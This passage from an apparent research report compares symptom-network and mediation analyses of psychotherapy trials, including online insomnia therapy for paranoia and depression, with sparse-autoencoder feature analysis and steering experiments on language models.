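The trial has important weaknesses. Only 18% of the treatment group opened all six sessions, and at week 10, 39% of that group answered the questionnaires, compared with 61% of the controls. Freeman and colleagues found that the benefits would remain significant even if the missing students in the treatment group had done somewhat worse than assumed. The students reported all the outcomes themselves and knew whether they were receiving the programme. Most had only mild psychotic experiences. An earlier trial by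 the same researchers reduced insomnia in patients with delusions and hallucinations, but with 50 patients it was too small to show whether these symptoms also improved.

### Did the treatment change only sleep?

Sleepio teaches relaxation, mindfulness and ways of questioning unrealistic beliefs, any of which might help an anxious or suspicious person even without improving their sleep. *Does online insomnia treatment reduce depressive symptoms?* points out that insomnia therapy shares several techniques with therapy for depression, such as exercise, a regular daily routine and work on negative thoughts.

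The timing of the effects in OASIS gives some reason to doubt that paranoia improved only because sleep did. By week 3, the treatment had produced 55% of its week-10 effect on insomnia but 82% of its week-10 effect on paranoia. These percentages are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance. But sleep restriction, the technique aimed most directly at sleep, began only in the third session, which 64% of the group never reached.

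Freeman and colleagues tried to answer the question with a mediation analysis, which compares the effect of treatment before and after adjusting for sleep. The treatment lowered paranoia by 2.27 points at week 10. Among people with equal insomnia scores, the difference was 0.97 points, so changes in sleep accounted for 58% of the effect. Sleep at week 3 accounted for 30% of the effect, while paranoia at week 3 accounted for only 3.8% of the later improvement in sleep.

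The low figure for the opposite direction is weak evidence about how paranoia affects sleep, because the treatment had reduced paranoia by only 0.15 standard deviations at week 3. Even if each standard deviation of paranoia changed sleep by a full standard deviation, this reduction would explain only 0.15/1.11, or 14%, of the effect on insomnia. The 58% figure is also uncertain, because the study randomized who received the treatment, not whose sleep improved. Students who relaxed more may have both slept better and felt less suspicious.

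A better control group helps with part of the problem. In *Effectiveness of app-based cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia on preventing major depressive disorder*, 708 young people with insomnia and mild depression used either an insomnia therapy app or an app with health education. The trial used the same two questionnaires for insomnia and depression as OASIS, so the results are comparable:

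| Extra improvement at the end of treatment | OASIS (usual care as control) | App trial (health education as control) |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, in points | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Depression, in points | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Points of depression per point of insomnia | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Some of the effect on depression in OASIS may therefore have come from receiving any programme, although the participants also differed. But depression still improved more with the insomnia app than with health education. The result was the same when the depression score left out its question about sleep, so the difference was not just better sleep being counted as less depression. The two groups hardly differed in depression after two sessions, but the app group had improved more by the fourth. *From Better Sleep to Improved Mood*, a 2026 review, describes the effect of insomnia therapy on depression in recent meta-analyses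 as small to moderate.

Narrower treatments would give clearer evidence. *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia* reports that limiting time in bed works even without the other components. If this alone reduced depression and paranoia, shared techniques such as challenging negative thoughts could not be the reason. But a strict daily routine might still improve mood directly.

### Tracing a treatment through the network

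Network intervention analysis tries to separate the symptoms a treatment affects directly from those that change because other symptoms did. Blanken, Van Der Zweerde and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it for people with both insomnia and depression in *Introducing Network Intervention Analysis to Investigate Sequential, Symptom-Specific Treatment Effects*. Researchers add the treatment to the symptom network as a variable that is 1 for treated people and 0 for controls. *Maintaining Outcomes of Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression* explains that they interpret a link between the treatment and a symptom as a direct effect. If a symptom changes but is connected to the treatment only through other symptoms, they interpret the change as an indirect effect.

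*The symptom-specific effectiveness of an internet-based intervention* (2019) applied this approach to an online treatment for depression. The treatment improved seven of nine symptoms. In the network analysis, the effects on guilt, poor concentration, fatigue and sleep problems appeared to be direct, and the other three indirect. In an exploratory analysis, people who scored higher on these four symptoms also benefited more from the treatment.

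The distinction depends on the network being correct, and imprecise measurement can create false links, as it does in surveys. Suppose a treatment directly affects only insomnia, with a correlation of −0.5, and insomnia affects fatigue, with a correlation of 0.6. If only 70% of the variance in the insomnia question reflects actual insomnia, a link of −0.11 between treatment and fatigue remains after controlling for that question, and it would be mistaken for a direct effect.

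Hidden causes can be even more misleading. Suppose the treatment again affects only insomnia, but insomnia doesn't affect fatigue, and the two correlate at 0.4 because chronic pain causes both. The treatment then leaves fatigue unchanged. But among people who sleep equally badly, the treated ones tend to have more pain, because they sleep badly despite the treatment. They are therefore more tired, and the network shows a positive link of 0.25 between treatment and fatigue, as if the treatment had made people tired.

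Random assignment lets us trust the estimated total effect on each symptom, but not its division into direct and indirect effects. Comparing treatments with different targets would be more informative. *Symptom-specific effects of cognitive therapy and behavior therapy for insomnia* (Blanken, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a trial in which 219 people received cognitive therapy, behaviour therapy or a place on a waiting list. If two therapies first improve different symptoms, and the same further symptoms improve later, that is better evidence for spreading than a network from one therapy.

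### Choosing targets from a patient's network

If symptoms cause one another, treating a symptom with many strong links should help more than treating an isolated one. Castro and colleagues describe an early test of this idea, which estimated a network of social anxiety symptoms in one sample and then examined symptoms during treatment in another. Central symptoms predicted how the others changed, but not on every measure, and a symptom's frequency was a more consistent predictor.

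Other researchers estimate a network for each patient. Levinson, Hunt and colleagues (2021), in *Using individual networks to identify treatment targets for eating disorder treatment*, asked 34 people with eating disorders to report their symptoms five times a day for 15 days and used the networks to select targets. A trial by Levinson's group then matched the treatment to each person's most central symptoms and found medium to large improvements on many measures. The trial had no control group that received the same amount of therapy for other symptoms, so these improvements may have had nothing to do with the choice of targets. *Using network analysis to personalize treatment for individuals with co-occurring restrictive eating* (2025) applied the approach to three patients who also had suicidal thoughts, but only to show how one could match treatments to their networks.

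In *Examining the utility of process-focused data driven psychological networks for individualizing psychological treatment* (Lavefjord, Sundström and colleagues, 2026), six people with chronic pain reported five times a day on how much pain interfered with their activities and on three problems that the therapy could address: avoiding unpleasant thoughts and feelings, lack of awareness of the present, and lack of engagement with personal goals. After at least two weeks of reports, each person received about two weeks of treatment for their most central problem and about two weeks for their least central one, in random order. Neither they nor their therapists knew which problem was more central.

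Pain interfered less with activities in four of the six people, but treating the most central problem was not generally better than treating the least central one. One participant's average interference score fell from 90 to 74 while she worked on her least central problem, then to 40 while she worked on her most central one. Another participant's score fell from 48 to 29 with the least central problem and rose to 37 with the most central. An earlier study by the same group used perceived causal networks, which patients draw themselves, and had more encouraging results. Participants generally improved less when the treatment targeted their least central problem.

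Six people are too few to show that centrality is useless, and the effects of the first treatment may have continued into the second. The comparison also mixes centrality with the type of therapy. For four of the six people, the two treatments were awareness training and acceptance training. If one of these works better for chronic pain, the results would appear to support or contradict choosing treatments by centrality, regardless of how the problems are linked. A larger trial could avoid this by giving each treatment both to people for whom its target is central and to people for whom it is not.

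## Features extracted from neural networks

In trials with people, important variables go unmeasured and treatments affect more than their targets. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can record and change any number inside the network. When they extract a feature from a language model, they still face a version of the same question, which is whether the network uses that feature or the feature is only a convenient summary of the network's activity.

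A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called the activation vector, which each layer of the network updates. GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers often study, uses 768 numbers per token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for directions, which are combinations of these numbers that each correspond to one concept.

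### A sum of directions

The usual tool for finding such directions, the sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction from a dictionary that the autoencoder learns, each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. An encoder calculates the strengths from x and sets most of them to zero, and a decoder then adds up the directions. Training typically minimizes

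(squared distance between x and the sum) + λ × (total of the strengths)

The second term is a penalty much like the one that removes weak links from symptom networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. On average, only 35 to 44 features were active on a token.

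The equation has the same form as a multi-factor model, in which each test score is a sum of factor scores weighted by their loadings.

| | Factor model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | People | Tokens that one network processes |
| Measured variables | Test scores | Numbers in the activation vector |
| Weights | Loadings | Dictionary directions |
| Values for each case | Factor scores | Feature strengths |
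| How many latent variables | Fewer than the tests | Usually more than the numbers |
| How many apply to one case | Usually all | A few dozen |

When there are more features than numbers in the vector, many sums of features can rebuild the same vector, and the penalty determines which one is used. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can rebuild all nine combinations, but so can a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

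The penalty is lower for the second dictionary. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A blue square then requires "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 produces the same vector at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training can therefore produce compound features even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

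### Unit or summary

Every feature is a pattern across many numbers, and many weights contribute to it, so a feature can have parts and still be a unit. It is a unit if the network computes its strength and later layers use that strength, and a summary if its strength is an index of many smaller quantities that later layers respond to separately.

A feature that is active on text about Albert Einstein could be interpreted as a unit or as a summary. As a unit, it would be an internal label from which later layers derive his profession or country of birth, much as temperature causes thermometer readings. As a summary, it would record that separate signals for physics, Germany and fame are all present, and later layers would use those signals directly. The feature would then resemble an economic index, which is calculated from its components.

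### A network in which both descriptions are true

For one kind of network, there is a proof that a hidden cause and direct interaction are two descriptions of the same distribution. A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units, which represent data, and hidden units. Each hidden unit connects to visible units, but no unit connects to another of its own kind. Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues (2011), in *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, studied a version in which each visible unit σᵢ is 1 or −1 and each hidden unit zₖ can take any value. If ξᵢₖ is the weight between them, the joint probability is

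P(σ, z) ∝ exp(−(β/2) Σₖ zₖ² + β Σᵢ,ₖ ξᵢₖσᵢzₖ)

where a larger β means less noise. No term in this formula links two visible units. To get the probabilities of the visible units alone, one integrates over the hidden ones. This takes the same Gaussian integral as the proof for the Ising model, used in the opposite direction, and gives

P(σ) ∝ exp((β/2) Σᵢ,ⱼ (Σₖ ξᵢₖξⱼₖ) σᵢσⱼ)

With the hidden units gone, the visible units are linked directly and form a Hopfield network. This model of memory stores patterns in its links and can restore a pattern from a damaged version. Each hidden unit of the Boltzmann machine has become one stored pattern. For example, if β = 1 and a single hidden unit has weights of 0.7 to two visible units, the visible units have a direct link of 0.49 and correlate at 0.45.

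The equivalence also predicts how many hidden units a machine can use. A Hopfield network of N units can retrieve at most about 0.14N patterns. In Barra and colleagues' simulations of Boltzmann machines with 1,000 visible units and little noise, patterns likewise remained stable up to roughly 140 hidden units. Researchers have also used the equivalence in the other direction, adding hidden units to a Hopfield model to find global patterns in protein folding, as *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020) describes.

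Experiments on the visible units do not distinguish the two machines either. This follows from the equations, though Barra and colleagues do not discuss it. Holding one visible unit of the small example at 1 gives the other a 73% probability of being 1 in both machines. The influence passes along the direct link in the Hopfield network and through the hidden unit in the Boltzmann machine. Unlike the common cause in a factor model, this hidden unit responds to the visible units as well as affecting them.

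The proof shows that a pattern can be a physical unit in one machine and exist only as a set of links in another, even when everything visible about the two machines is the same. It does not show that the features of language models are equivalent to direct interactions, because information passes through language models in one direction, so they are not Boltzmann machines.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

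If features are units that a network acquires during training, an untrained network should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which marked words in new examples activated the feature.

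In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. A random network preserves some structure because it processes the word "river" with the same weights every time, and a dictionary can pick up this structure. A clear description of a feature is therefore no more evidence that the network learned a concept than a strong first component is evidence that test scores have a common cause.

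Training did make a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, whereas features in random networks mostly remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well capture learned computations in trained models, but their result shows that the usual scores cannot establish this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the encoder's weights at random values, or kept the directions close to a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing information stored in the model, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The third version still left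 the directions room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to its start. This objection does not apply to the other two versions, because their random values were fixed.

A second test used artificial data in which each vector of 100 numbers combined about 20 of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, so the vectors held enough information to identify nearly all the features. Another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 in that condition but still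 accounted for about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reproduce activations quite well using directions that did not generate them.

### Features that split and merge

If there is one correct list of features, dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer should contain the same features. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature was new if it improved the reconstruction, while a worse reconstruction meant the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. Under a similarity measure that approximates this test, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete and not just coarser.

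Many other features in the larger dictionaries were versions of features in the smaller ones. Some were finer divisions of one feature, and others resembled several at once, like the blue square. To study these compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, describing each with about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The Einstein feature, for example, split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given such a list, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

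These results are strong evidence against a unique list of basic features, but weaker evidence against the idea that a particular feature is a unit. The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance of the large dictionary, so many features contain something their parts do not. A real internal label for Einstein would also probably overlap with the direction for scientists, because later layers should often process him much as they process other scientists.

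Alternatively, the parts may combine by more than addition. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), sparse autoencoder features follow from tensor product representations, which bind a word to a role, such as "actor" to subject. A feature for "actor as subject" would then combine the word and its role by construction.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built such combinations into the decoder. They use the example of Starbucks, which means more than the presence of "star" and "coffee" in the same text. Their decoder has extra directions for pairs and triples of features, each multiplied by the product of the features' strengths:

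x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ,ⱼ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

Across four language models, the strengths in this version predicted known properties of a text about 8% better on average, with a similar reconstruction error. The pair weights were almost unrelated to how often two features occurred together (r = 0.06), whereas the covariances of features in ordinary autoencoders followed co-occurrence closely (r = 0.82). This suggests that the products capture more than how often features occur together in the text. But the same Starbucks vector can come from one feature of its own or from a product of two others, and we cannot tell from a good reconstruction which the network uses.

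### Removing features in combination

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, went beyond reconstruction and intervened. For each prompt they took the 16 strongest features at one point in a model, removed different subsets of them, and measured a behaviour such as the choice between a singular and a plural verb. If g is the measured behaviour, the interaction of two features A and B is

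g(both kept) − g(only A kept) − g(only B kept) + g(neither kept)

It is zero if their effects are additive. Ma and colleagues fitted a sum of individual effects to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128.

The features were compared with random rotations, which mix the same 16 contributions into 16 others without changing their total. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, a sum of individual effects predicted behaviour better for the features than for the rotations. For verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the sum left 2% of the variation unexplained with the features and 12% with the rotations. This is good evidence that features are more than an arbitrary way of dividing up an activation, but random mixtures are a weak comparison. A single feature for "blue square" and a pair of features for "blue" and "square" could both do better than random mixtures, so a harder test would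 compare dictionaries of different sizes.

Adding interactions between pairs improved the predictions in all 18 cases, though the predictions were usually already accurate. The average correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions mattered far more when the researchers added features instead of removing them. Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour. The researchers tried combinations of 16 published steering directions on a test of general knowledge. Individual effects left 64% of the variation in the model's response unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

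Two features interact here when later layers respond to their combination, even if neither changes the strength of the other. These interactions therefore differ from the links in a symptom network.

### Features that act on later features

The closest counterpart to a symptom network is an attribution graph, which shows how features in earlier layers contribute to features in later layers and finally to the output. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025 by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the method. The graph's arrows have a known direction, unlike the lines in most symptom networks. But the arrows connect features from a dictionary, so a different dictionary would give a different graph. Ma and colleagues also point out that knowing what single components do does not establish what they do together.

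Experiments that change an internal representation and control where the effect can go are more direct. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived one direction for each token in the vocabulary, without a sparse autoencoder, by calculating how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Only about 25 of these directions were clearly active at any moment, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the activations.

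In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of its activations with a rugby component of equal size, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's overall representation of each concept into the part that the token directions could express, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. After scaling both parts to the same size, they swapped one concept for another. Swapping the first part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

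Even that 5% seems to have worked through the token directions, because the remainder had no effect in this experiment when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant directions at their original values in every layer. They fixed the intermediate variable itself, whereas Freeman and colleagues could adjust for sleep only statistically in their trial of insomnia therapy.

The experiment shows that part of a representation can matter much more for a behaviour than its share of the variance suggests. This is a difficulty for sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce variance. The experiment also gives qualified support to the idea that later layers use some directions as units. Gurnee and colleagues selected the directions for their effect on words, which partly explains an advantage in naming things. The small part also combined up to 16 token directions, so the result does not identify any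 one of them as the unit.

### Where mutual reinforcement could occur

The rest of this comparison with mutualism and symptom networks is this report's own argument. Two features cannot strengthen each other, as abilities do under mutualism, while a language model processes a text once, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues mention the same limit when they compare their token directions with a theory of the brain that relies on loops.

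A loop can form when the model writes, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. A feature for French that makes a French word more likely will soon be active again. Two features could sustain each other through the text in the same way. A feature for anger might lead to an insult, which activates a feature for conflict, which leads to angrier text. This would resemble a symptom network, and with strong enough effects it could have two stable states. To test this, researchers would have to suppress one feature during a long piece of writing and see whether the other fades in the text that follows.

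Training is the other place for mutual reinforcement. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and has to learn to multiply by s. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes the weights at the rates

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

so each weight grows faster if the other is larger. If both start at the same small positive value, their product p follows

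dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

which is the S-shaped curve of a single ability in the mutualism model. With s = 1, the product grows 25 times as fast at 0.5 as it does at 0.01.

The two models differ in what determines the final levels. In the mutualism model, abilities correlate because they raise one another's final levels. In the network, the training data determine the final level s, and the weights' effect on each other only makes the network reach it sooner. Parts of a network can therefore depend on each other during learning without producing anything like a positive manifold.

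### One network instead of many people

The g factor summarises differences between people, and the general factor in benchmark scores summarises differences between models. Features summarise differences between the tokens that a single model processes. Features are therefore closer to one patient's personal network, and a result about one model's features need not hold for another model.

A network's features for Paris and France will often be active together because texts about one tend to mention the other. The text is a common cause, so the correlation is no evidence that either feature affects the other. Unlike a psychologist who suspects an unmeasured cause, a researcher studying the network can vary this cause directly by writing texts that mention Paris without France.

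Researchers can measure every variable inside the network without error, and they can run the same input again with one change. Choosing the variables is still difficult because, although researchers know every step of the calculation, they can divide it into features in many ways. A psychologist, by contrast, knows what the vocabulary score is but not what produced it.

### Changing the whole or changing a part

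Successful steering does not prove that a feature is a unit. If the Einstein feature only summarizes signals for science, Germany and fame, adding its direction strengthens all three, and the model still writes more about Einstein. Similarly, a policy that helps every company raises the economic index, even though the index is not the cause.

Changing one part and measuring the effect on the others is more informative. Suppose researchers weaken the signal for Germany in one layer and measure the signals for science and fame in later layers. If the signals support one another, the other two should weaken as well. If an earlier Einstein feature produces all three signals separately, the other two should stay the same, while weakening that earlier feature should weaken all three. Ma and colleagues ran experiments close to this design, but they measured the model's behaviour and not the strength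 of other features in later layers.

Overlap between directions makes the experiment harder to interpret. If the Einstein direction consists of four perpendicular parts of equal size, removing one also lowers the strength of the Einstein feature by a quarter. Later layers might respond to that drop rather than to the missing part.

Later layers might also calculate an Einstein feature from the remaining signals and use it to adjust the others. The signals for science and fame would then weaken even though neither depends directly on the signal for Germany, just as fixing one visible unit of a Boltzmann machine affects the others. Researchers could test this with the method of Gurnee and colleagues by holding the later Einstein feature at its original strength. If the other signals still weakened, the influence would have to reach them by another route.
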